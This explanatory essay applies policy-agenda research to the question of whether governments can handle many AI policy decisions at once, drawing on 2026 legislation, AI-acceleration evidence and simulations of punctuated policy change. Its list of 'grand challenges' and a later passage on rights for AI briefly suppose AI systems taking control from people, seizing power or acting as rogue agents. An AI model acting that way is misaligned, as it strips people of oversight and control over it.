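# Can governments handle many AI-driven policy problems at once?

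## How governments divide their attention among problems

Policy-agenda research is a branch of political science that studies which problems governments take up, and in what order. A policy agenda is the set of problems that a government body, such as a parliament, a ministry or a president, is paying attention to at a given time. It is much shorter than the list of problems that people want solved, and the process of filling it is called agenda setting. This research is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because governments may face many major decisions within a short period if AI progresses rapidly, and it is not obvious that they can take them all up, let alone settle them.

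The United States Congress faced several AI policy problems at once in September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that addressed whether AI firms should have a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm), whether the federal government should have the power to block unsafe models, and whether federal law should override state AI laws. Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of other AI bills, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the time to act before the November elections had essentially run out. By September 28, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a fairly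 weak one on consumers' electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

The same hundred senators faced all of these decisions along with the rest of their legislative work. Can a government handle many such decisions at once, and if not, which ones does it drop?

### Counting attention

Researchers can track a legislature's attention by counting public records such as hearings. For a book published in 1993, the American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed nuclear power, pesticides and other issues through more than 22,000 news stories and 6,500 congressional hearings. They read only the title or abstract of each document and noted little besides its date and topic. They then asked the National Science Foundation to fund a database of every congressional hearing since 1947, but it refused because it thought the job impossible,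 as Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman (2019) recall in *Comparative Policy Agendas*.

The database now covers 103,077 congressional hearings from 1946 to 2021, about 1,350 a year, and a companion file covers 463,929 bills from 1947 to 2016. Other files cover statutes, executive orders, court cases, budgets and opinion polls. Teams elsewhere copied the method, and their network, the Comparative Agendas Project, lists 19 country, state and European Union projects, with ten more in development.

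Coders give each hearing, bill or law a code from a common codebook of 21 major topics, such as health, energy and defense, and 213 subtopics. Because these series share the same codes, a researcher can work out what share of a year's hearings concerned energy and whether energy's share of new laws rose or fell with it. The American budget series fits the topics less neatly because it follows the federal budget office's accounting categories, so the project supplies a table that grades how closely each category matches a topic.

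Shares also make it possible to measure how widely activity is spread. Jones, Baumgartner and de la Mare (2005), in *The Supply of Information and the Size of Government*, borrow a formula called entropy from Claude Shannon's theory of communication:

H = −Σ p(x) · log p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of items that fall in category x, and the sum runs over all categories. H ranges from 0, when every hearing in a year concerns the same topic, to about 3.04 (using natural logarithms), when hearings are spread evenly across all 21 topics.

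The counts have limits. Two coders working separately give the same code in 75 to 90 percent of cases before the teams clean the data. The codes do not record which side an action favored or how the speaker framed the issue. They also record the policy rather than the problem behind it, which critics often object to. Measures against terrorism, for instance, are coded under military intelligence, airline safety or immigration, depending on what each measure does. Similarly, a bill on power for data centers would go under energy, a bill on workers who lose their jobs to AI under labor, and a bill on autonomous weapons under defense. Counting attention to AI itself requires searching the text of the records.

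Language models are making that search easier. In *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026), a large language model labels training examples, and a smaller multilingual model trained on them assigns the project's topics to over 8 million speeches from 28 European parliaments.

### Plentiful information, scarce attention

The agenda may be short because leaders lack attention, rather than information about most problems. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in a 1971 essay that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the passage, along with Simon's point that most of the cost of information falls on the reader rather than the producer.

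Simon described a foreign office whose teletype machines fell behind with incoming dispatches when a lot was happening in the world. The office replaced them with much faster line printers, but apparently no one asked whether officials, including the foreign minister, could read that many more messages. Caulfield (2018) includes the story among the extracts in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*.

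This rests on Simon's broader idea of bounded rationality. People pursue goals and think strategically, but they have a small short-term memory and can think consciously about only one thing at a time. Jones and Baumgartner base their account of government on this idea in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). They describe a decision as having four stages: someone notices a problem, decides what kind of problem it is, assembles possible responses and picks one. They emphasize the first stage, because nobody can choose a response to a problem they have not noticed, whereas most theories of choice concentrate on the last.

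Narrow attention also makes it hard to weigh problems against each other. Jones and Baumgartner point out that more Americans died in traffic accidents in the month after September 11, 2001, than in the attacks, yet most people would recoil from moving money from homeland security to road safety. Leaders who cannot make such comparisons calmly tend to prioritize by emotion and take up whatever has angered voters or organized groups.

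Legislators in Washington have more information than standard economics would predict. Economists usually treat information as a costly good that people supply only for payment, which implies that legislators should be short of it. Jones and colleagues attribute the surplus to competition. An interest group or agency that withholds an awkward fact can expect a rival to reveal it, so it gains little by withholding and can at least shape the debate by supplying its own version. Overlapping committees add to the flow because no single committee can control what the chamber hears about a subject. Much of this information is biased, and someone has to sort it.

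More information also tends to create more work for governments. Jones and colleagues applied the entropy measure to congressional committees since the Second World War and found that a more diverse supply of information led to a larger government, in both staff and budgets, while a larger government did not by itself produce more information. In *The Politics of Information*, Baumgartner and Jones add that a government that searches thoroughly will almost certainly find new problems. Better monitoring of AI would therefore probably lengthen the list of decisions at first.

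### Many issues at once, then one at a time

Governments handle thousands of matters at once. The Postal Service delivers the mail whatever the Energy Department is doing. Simon called this parallel processing, in which an organization divides its work among specialized units that operate at the same time. Congress can hold roughly 1,350 hearings a year only because it spreads them over many committees.

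Most public business stays at this level, in what political scientists call policy subsystems. A subsystem is a community of specialists in one subject, typically the members of a congressional committee, an agency's officials and the interest groups they deal with. They know the subject and each other, and they adjust policy in small steps, mostly out of public view.

Serial processing means taking issues one at a time, or at most a few at a time. It happens wherever a single body or person has to decide, such as on a chamber's floor, in a cabinet, or at a president's desk. Jones and Baumgartner argue that a legislature can partly escape it by deferring to its committees. If the chamber accepts whatever the committee recommends, the members' limited attention hardly matters. But a controversial bill needs a debate in the full chamber if representative government is to mean anything, and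 even a routine vote takes time. Leaders also have to supervise the work they delegate, so each new unit takes some of their attention. Jones and Baumgartner call the limit at the top the bottleneck of attention, and they treat it as variable. The capacity of the American agenda rose and fell after 1945, and it shrank when conservatives argued that government had grown too large.

The move from many issues at once to a single one is known as the serial shift. American crime policy went through it in the 1960s. Until late in that decade, the federal government played only a modest part in fighting crime. Then crime rose, disorder spread through many cities, and three measures increased together: press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it. The issue moved from specialists to the president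 and the full Congress, which passed a major statute in 1968, the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act. Federal spending on crime and justice, adjusted for inflation, doubled from 1969 to 1972. The three measures then diverged, and crime policy returned to its specialist subsystem. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), who describe this case in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, decline to say which of the three came first, since each reinforced the others.

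An issue can wait decades for major reform. *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, by Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic, gives the example of Germany's citizenship law of 1913, which outlasted the Weimar Republic and the Third Reich. Governments adjusted the rules in 1977 and 1990, but parliament replaced the law only in 1999, after public debate had moved from the place of guest workers to the civic identity of everyone born in the country.

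Some AI proposals were still near the start of this path in mid-2026. In June, two members of the House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that would suspend state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described it as another in a growing line of frameworks on Capitol Hill. Interested members can revise such a draft many times without using any of the chamber's time, but it cannot become law until the chamber takes it up.

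The shift also changes what happens in committee. Lewallen, in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, found that issues that caused more conflict at the decision stage also drew more separate "views" in committee, which members attach to reports on bills when they disagree with colleagues. The link was short-lived, and the evidence for it was strongest in the environment, international affairs, and science and technology, the last of which would include much AI legislation. Lewallen suggests that committee chairs may take up disputes they had been avoiding, or may provoke new ones by breaking their committee's customs. If so, an issue may become harder to settle just as leaders turn to it.

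### Attention, agreement and staff

When a government fails to act on a problem, observers often say that it was overwhelmed. The word covers three different conditions.

An issue lacks attention when the people with the power to decide on it have not yet taken it up. They may already know about it, and specialists may have a good proposal ready.

Lack of agreement means a government has taken up an issue but cannot settle on an answer. Jones and Baumgartner regard this as the harder obstacle in American government: "Agenda access is comparatively simple; policy commitments come hard." A bill has to pass two chambers, often with more than a bare majority, and get past the president. The effort of getting so many people to agree is a large part of what they call friction.

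A government lacks staff when it has made a decision but has too few people to carry it out. For example, passing a law that let the US government block unsafe AI models would not provide the officials needed to test the models, judge the results and defend those judgments in court.

A rough way to tell the three apart is to imagine that leaders had an extra free month. An issue that lacked only attention would move forward, while one that lacked agreement might stay deadlocked. An agency short of engineers would barely benefit, because it would still have to find the money and hire them.

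The Senate's September is a mixed case on this test. The calendar was short, but senators did negotiate over AI safety, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Lawmakers were "all over the map" even within their own parties (Touchberry, 2026, *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*). This suggests that lack of agreement was a bigger obstacle than lack of time, at least for the safety bill, though negotiators might have found a compromise with another month. Most of the dozens of other AI bills never got a turn, so it is unclear whether a majority would have backed them.

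The limits also worsen one another. A bill that members disagree on takes more floor time than one they agree on, so a deadlock over one AI question leaves less attention for the rest. Staff can matter before a decision as well as after it. Washington Monthly's *Low Information Lawmakers* (2015) described a decline in the staff of congressional committees, who prepare issues for the floor. With fewer of them, Congress can examine fewer issues at once, so the decline counts here as a loss of attention. The staff limit refers only to the people who carry out a government's decisions.

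## How many AI decisions might reach governments, and how quickly

Limits on attention, agreement and staff matter most when decisions arrive faster than governments can make them. This section covers major decisions, which are choices with large or lasting effects that need a statute, a major regulation, a treaty or a decision by a head of government. AI will probably create many of them, but researchers disagree widely about how quickly they will arrive. Some expect a century's worth within a decade, while others expect them over several decades, much as happened with the problems of electricity.

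### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI capable of doing research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. Governments would then face hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession.

The argument compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The paper estimates that companies could run about 25 times as many AI "researchers" each year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold annually and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. This hardly affects total research effort while AI contributes little, but once AI does as much research as people do, the total starts to grow at a rate closer to AI's. The paper estimates that AI will probably reach that point within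 two decades, and perhaps much sooner.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then ask how much more research effort it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. The easiest discoveries come first, and adding more researchers at the same time helps less and less. Allowing for both, they calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years, or roughly double every year. To be cautious, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, since drug trials and laboratory experiments cannot speed up as much as thinking can. Even in their conservative scenario, where the largest training runs have stopped growing and AI does not accelerate its own improvement, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten million-fold in a decade. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

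The margin is wide enough that the conclusion would hold even with large errors in the growth rates. It could still fail if AI never becomes a good substitute for human researchers, or if experiments limit progress far more than assumed.

The last step runs from technology to politics. The authors use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling would significantly affect the value of present and future lives. Their list covers:

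- AI systems taking control away from people
- new weapons, such as engineered pathogens, swarms of tiny drones and far larger nuclear arsenals
- extreme concentration of power, for instance through an automated army loyal to one leader
- technologies that let a regime lock in its values for a very long time
- legal rules for AI agents, and the welfare and rights of digital beings
- ownership of resources in space
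- competition that rewards countries and companies for cutting corners on safety
- AI-driven persuasion, and the risk that people ignore good advice from AI
- the sharing of much greater wealth
- challenges that nobody has thought of yet

Most of these problems require several decisions. On AI agents alone, governments would have to settle who is liable for the harm an agent causes, how people can prove online that they are human, and whether a country must hand over a rogue agent that has crossed its border.

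"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" imagines the century from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster, to show how that pace would affect decision-making. The Cuban missile crisis, which took 13 days in 1962, would last 31 hours. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov would have less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

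If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen sooner. But better technology does not make people think or negotiate ten times faster, and many political institutions keep to fixed schedules. The paper compares the result to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This mismatch would do the most harm where governments handle one task at a time.

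### The case for a slower arrival

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change the world over decades. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which transformed society.

Their argument depends on the long process between a new capability and its effects. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divides this process into four stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters try the product, for example by building simple apps. Finally, people and organizations adapt their habits, structures and rules.

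Each stage has its own speed limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models nearly a year after their first release. Use rose sharply only when OpenAI made ChatGPT switch to them automatically. Organizations can be much slower than individuals. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the consequences of failing to modernize it are obvious.

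They therefore think AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it rather than when a laboratory develops it, which gives governments many chances to intervene. Even AI that improved its own design would not remove these limits, because most of them lie outside the technology. A better model cannot, for instance, reorganize a hospital or repeal a licensing law by itself. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the essay, adds that progress in this account depends on feedback between research and real-world use. By contrast, in the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation.

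If AI arrived slowly, governments would face mostly the same problems, but fewer of them each year. Thirty major decisions come to one a year if spread over thirty years, but ten a year if spread over three. Governments would have some control over the pace, since the last stage includes changes in law. A slow legislature delays the problems that come with uses of AI that need legal permission, but it doesn't delay problems from AI that needs no permission, such as most chatbots.

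Gradual change can still be hard to foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companions and the harms of flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people predicted has not happened. Governments could therefore have time to respond to each problem but little warning of which one comes next.

One objection is that this account fits the economy but not AI's dangers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) discusses a critic who finds the economic record so far consistent with a normal technology but fears that AI could quickly become dangerous in many fields, for example through cyberattacks and biology. The essay favors making society more resilient through ordinary policy. It also acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, so they still have decisions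 to make under this approach.

### Evidence from 2026

The most direct evidence on whether AI speeds up research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

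The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than a doubling of researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. Better models come from better algorithms and from more computing power. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

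rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × experimental computing power)

Making discoveries two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labor if computing power for experiments stays the same. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates, with wide uncertainty, that researchers now need a speed-up of about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. On these figures, bottlenecks offset most of AI's contribution even inside the laboratory, before any customer adopts anything.

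OpenAI's data also show an acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predict text from the company's codebase. The models' prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

These accelerations may not continue. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's jump came in late 2025 and might be the same one-time gain arriving later. If so, the pace would settle at a higher level instead of continuing to rise. Direct experiments have not resolved the matter. METR (2026) reports that software developers took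 19 percent longer with AI tools in early 2025. It thought the tools were probably more helpful by early 2026, but it had only very weak evidence of how much, because developers were reluctant to take part on the terms offered.

METR's result supports the first step of MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, that AI can speed up research on AI, but it does not show a tenfold acceleration across all of technology. It also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that AI researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself, but their main prediction is that effects will be slow even if capabilities advance quickly.

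Evidence on adoption is more directly relevant to that prediction. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. This growth shows that customers are buying AI quickly, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they have reorganized their work around it, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be the slowest stage.

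The strongest evidence that AI-driven policy problems won't all arrive slowly came on December 5, 2026. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The problem went straight from the laboratory to the US government, without the public first adopting the models.

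How quickly a problem reaches governments probably depends on whether it requires widespread use of AI. Job losses and children's dependence on chatbots build up as millions of people and firms adopt AI, which gives governments some time. Finding a new way to break encryption or design a pathogen takes only one capable model and someone willing to use it, so governments may have less time to respond.

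Governments may also learn of a problem long after it begins. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. It published this view almost four months later, so a government that relied on such reports would have had that much less time to respond.

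### What has already arrived

Counting bills is the simplest way to measure what has reached legislatures, but it overstates the number of separate problems. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, includes 27 bills from 2025 and 2026 on civil liberties and consumer protection alone. These bills address about eleven problems when grouped by subject. Five concern sexual images that are AI-made or shared without consent, five concern fraud and four concern elections. By August 3, 2026, one of the 27 had become law and another had passed the Senate.

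State legislatures also consider AI bills, separately from Congress. *Mapping AI Policy* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a tracker for AI bills run by MultiState, a firm that monitors legislation. State bills overlap even more than federal ones because many legislatures can take up the same problem, but each legislature still has to make its own decision.

Bills also miss decisions that belong to agencies, courts or diplomats. Six problems that governments faced between September and December 2026 show the range:

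- Data-center power: in late September, Congress was considering the measure on consumers' electricity costs. Steptoe also lists a much more drastic bill that would halt the construction of AI data centers until Congress passes wider AI legislation.
- Chatbots and children: eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). A package of child-safety rules that covers chatbots had passed the House in June.
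- Autonomous weapons: governments at a UN conference agreed on November 21 to start developing international rules. They gave experts two years to draft them and left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).
- Limits on frontier models: after the Senate's talks on blocking unsafe models stalled in September, OpenAI's leaders proposed on November 30 that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).
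- Chip smuggling: Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on December 3 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with the company's chips, according to PBS News in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).
- Cryptographic weaknesses: the two companies' announcement on December 5 left governments to decide how quickly to make others replace vulnerable systems. Both companies plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027.

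The table puts the most pressing decisions first. Its entries on deadlines and reversibility are rough judgments, apart from the dates.

| Decision | Deadline | Reversibility | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly to replace weak cryptography | Before attackers find the same flaws; date unknown | Very low, since stolen data stays stolen | Security agencies, standards bodies, heads of government |
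| Whether to limit frontier models | The next large gain in capability, possibly within months | Low once a developer offers a model for download | Congress and the president; many governments for a global limit |
| How to stop chip smuggling | No fixed date, but each shipment adds to the problem | Low for chips already abroad | Commerce Department, Congress |
| How chatbots may treat children | January 3, 2027, for bills now in Congress | High for the rules, low for harm to a child | Congress, state legislatures, courts |
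| Who pays for data-center power | Construction schedules, over several years | Moderate for prices, low for finished power plants | Congress, state and federal energy regulators |
| What rules govern autonomous weapons | Late 2028 for the experts' draft | Lower as armies come to rely on them | Governments at the UN conference |

The January date applies to every pending federal bill, because bills lapse when a Congress ends. Four of the six decisions in the table involve Congress, so they may be harder to manage than if each fell to a different institution.

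### Why the decisions come in clusters

Because AI problems share causes, they are more likely to coincide than unrelated problems such as a drought and a banking crisis. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if AI drives broad technological progress, the resulting challenges are unlikely to be narrow.

AI policy problems can arrive together partly because models are general-purpose. Training that makes a model better at mathematics and programming can also make it better at finding security flaws, doing office work and helping with biology research, so a single release can raise questions for several agencies at once. Competing companies also develop models with similar abilities at around the same time, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in cryptography.

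The boom in chips and data centers also creates several policy problems at once. It raises electricity demand, makes advanced chips more valuable to smugglers and puts pressure on export rules.

Some decisions also depend on each other. Legal rights for AI systems might reduce their incentive to seize power, or might make a takeover easier, so a government could not sensibly decide on rights without considering control. Legislators sometimes link problems themselves. The data-center moratorium would last until Congress had dealt with safety reviews of AI products, workers' share of the gains and consumers' energy costs.

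A government is much more likely to face many AI decisions at once if they arrive in clusters. Suppose that AI creates an average of 12 major decisions a year. If they arrive independently and at random, the government faces an average of three per quarter, and eight or more in only about 1 percent of quarters. Suppose instead that the decisions come from an average of three random, independent events a year, such as major model releases, each of which creates four decisions. The government then faces no decisions in nearly half of all quarters, but eight or more in about 17 percent. In general, if each event creates k decisions, the variance in the number of decisions per quarter is k times as large as if the same average number arrived independently.

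A government that could make four decisions a quarter would have more than enough capacity for the year. But if the decisions arrived in clusters, it would receive more than it could handle in about one out of every six quarters.

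## Why policy change comes in long pauses and sudden jumps

A government with more problems than it can handle tends to leave most policies almost unchanged for years and then change a few of them a great deal. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium and each sudden, large change a punctuation.

Social Security, the American public pension system, went through such a pause in the 1940s. After major amendments in 1939, Congress made only two very minor adjustments before 1950. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman urged reform, advisory commissions recommended it, and members of Congress introduced 54 bills on it in 1941 alone. Expansion would have raised money at first, since new contributors would have paid in for years before they retired. In August 1950, Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77 percent and covered far more people. Spending on the program, adjusted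 for inflation, grew by 3 percent in the fiscal year before the law, 25 percent in the next, and 37 percent in the one after that.

*Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) uses this case to argue that "gridlock" is an incomplete description of American government. The same obstacles that blocked small reforms for a decade also made the eventual reform large.

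### Many indicators or one

The older account of policy change, incrementalism, treats each year's policy as last year's policy plus a small adjustment:

Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here Pₜ is the policy in year t, such as a program's budget, and eₜ is an adjustment that outsiders can treat as random. If this model fully described policy change, many years of changes would form a bell-shaped normal distribution, with plenty of moderate changes and almost no extreme ones. But most changes in US federal budget categories from 1947 to 2003 were very small, few were moderate, and far more were extreme than a normal distribution would produce.

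Jones and Baumgartner, in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, trace the difference to the way officials use information. Suppose that officials follow several imperfect indicators of a problem. The sensible approach is to combine them in a weighted average:

L = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₖIₖ

Each I is an indicator, and each w is a weight that reflects how relevant and reliable the indicator is. Officials change policy in proportion to L. The central limit theorem implies that the sum of many independent influences is roughly normally distributed, even if the separate influences are not, as long as none dominates. Officials who respond proportionately to many indicators will therefore produce normally distributed changes in policy. Incrementalism implicitly assumes this kind of updating.

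Jones and Baumgartner checked the argument with a simulation. They generated 10,000 random values for each of five indicators, distorted each indicator in a different way (cubing one and taking the logarithm of another, for instance) and added the five together. To describe the shape of the result, they used kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of Z⁴

Z is the number of standard deviations between a value and the mean. Because kurtosis raises Z to the fourth power, a change five standard deviations from the mean counts 625 times as much as a change one standard deviation away. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The sum of the five distorted indicators had a kurtosis of 2.94, so it was very close to normal.

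They then changed only how much attention the simulated decision-maker gave each indicator, weighting one at 0.8 and the other four at 0.05 each. Kurtosis rose to 5.65.

Officials often behave more like the second simulation. Jones and Baumgartner give the example of Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees. Policymakers had plenty of information that something was wrong, but they treated it as irrelevant until photographs appeared. Similarly, a government that judged AI mainly by its effect on unemployment might have seen little reason to act before Anthropic and OpenAI reported weaknesses in cryptography. The neglected indicators keep changing, so the eventual correction has to be larger.

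### Three ways to respond to a signal

Institutions also make policy change harder, even when officials read the signals correctly. According to Jones and Baumgartner, officials have to notice that they need to make a decision, gather information about it, reach agreement with everyone whose consent they need, and then complete the formal steps. The two researchers expect reaching agreement to take much more effort than completing the formal steps in a system of separated powers.

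They compare three simple rules for how a policy response R depends on the strength of a signal S:

- No costs: R = bS
- Fixed costs: R = bS − C
- Costs that interact with the signal: R = bS × C

In each rule, b is how strongly the government reacts. Under the first, a signal twice as strong produces a response twice as large. Under the second, the government ignores weak signals and reacts proportionately once a signal is strong enough to cover the cost C.

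Jones and Baumgartner argue that a fixed cost would not greatly alter the pattern of change. This holds for the signals that get through, but it leaves out the periods when the government does nothing. If signals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, b is 1 and the fixed cost C is 1, the kurtosis of all responses, including the zeros, is about 12. A threshold alone is therefore enough to produce long pauses and occasional jumps.

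The third rule is the one they consider realistic. A weak signal meets high resistance relative to its strength, because hardly anyone will work to change the status quo over it. As the signal strengthens, resistance can weaken, and some former opponents may join the winning side and push for more. C then works as a multiplier that shrinks the response to weak signals and enlarges the response to strong ones.

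Nobody knows the exact shape of this relationship, so the simulations approximate it with the cube of the signal (R = bS³). With b = 1, a signal of 0.5 produces a response of 0.125, while a signal of 2, which is four times as strong, produces a response of 8, which is 64 times as large. When Jones and Baumgartner cubed normally distributed signals once, to represent the difficulty of noticing problems, kurtosis rose from 3 to about 36. Cubing the results again, to represent the difficulty of getting a response through an institution, raised it to 977.

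The sizes of these numbers depend on the cube, which is an arbitrary choice. The direction of the effect is more robust, but it has exceptions. For example, if officials react strongly at first and then calm down, which a square-root curve can represent, the first step gives a kurtosis of 2.5, below the normal distribution's 3.

### Pressure that builds up

These rules treat each signal separately, but unsolved problems usually carry over from one year to the next. Jones and Baumgartner therefore built a second simulation with the political scientist James Stimson. In each period, the government faces a new signal plus whatever it left unanswered earlier. If the total is above a threshold C, the government responds to all of it. Otherwise, it responds to only a fraction, λ (lambda), and the rest carries over.

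Suppose that C is 2, λ is 0.2, and a problem sends four signals, each weaker than the one before:

| Period | Carried over | New signal | Total pressure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.8 | 1.52 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.7 | 1.92 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.53 | 0.6 | 2.13 | 2.13 |

The government's largest response comes in the fourth period, when the signal is weakest. That response makes up for earlier signals the government had not fully acted on, so the four responses and the four signals each add up to 3.0. It looks like a wild overreaction to a minor event only if the fourth period is viewed alone. For a government to overcorrect in the full sense, something has to amplify its response beyond the accumulated need.

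A lower threshold would have produced earlier and smaller corrections. With C at 1, the responses would be 0.18, 1.52, 0.14 and 1.16.

Pressure can also fade before it reaches the threshold. If the fourth signal were −0.6 because the problem had eased, the total would fall to 0.93 and the government would respond with only 0.19. Jones and Baumgartner describe this as the situation "blowing over". The same could happen with AI legislation in 2026. Dozens of stalled bills and very few laws resemble Social Security in the 1940s, but they do not guarantee that a major law will follow.

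Jones and Baumgartner ran the simulation for a million periods at a time with normally distributed signals. With a high threshold of three standard deviations and λ at 0.4, responses had a kurtosis of 371. When λ was 1, so that the government always responded in full, kurtosis stayed at 3 whatever the threshold. The high-friction results resembled real federal budget changes, but the real changes had a sharper peak and fatter tails. Jones and Baumgartner concluded that friction cannot fully account for budgets, probably because their simulation left out imitation and the limits of human attention.

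### Thirty-two series from three countries

The theory makes two predictions that researchers can test against records. Changes in what governments do should always have higher kurtosis than a normal distribution, and kurtosis should rise at later stages of policymaking, where more people have to agree.

Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues tested both on 32 series from the United States, Denmark and Belgium in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (2009). They divided the series into inputs (such as elections and news coverage), policy processes (such as bills, hearings and laws) and budgets. For most series, they measured how much each policy topic's share of activity changed from one year to the next. Their main statistic was L-kurtosis, which is less sensitive to single outliers than ordinary kurtosis and is about 0.123 for a normal distribution.

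| Series | United States | Denmark | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 0.22 to 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Bills | 0.21 (House), 0.23 (Senate) | 0.26 (with government reports) | 0.32 |
| Hearings or parliamentary questions | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.27 to 0.35 | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Laws | 0.25 | not measured | 0.29 |
| Budgets | 0.48 to 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.49 | 0.64 |

None of the 32 series was normal by this measure, which supports the first prediction. Budgets had by far the highest values in all three countries, despite the large differences between the American presidential system and the two parliamentary ones. Wars probably do not explain this, because earlier work on French spending since 1820, which Baumgartner and colleagues cite, found nearly as strong a pattern after leaving out years of war and occupation.

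The second prediction holds up less well for series other than budgets. American statutes have an L-kurtosis of 0.25, which makes them less punctuated than House hearings (0.33) and House elections (0.30). The prediction was the opposite, because passing a law takes much more agreement. Belgian laws also scored lower than Belgian bills. The seven American policy-process series average 0.26, the same as the four input series. They are clearly more punctuated only on ordinary kurtosis, which Baumgartner and colleagues consider the less accurate measure.

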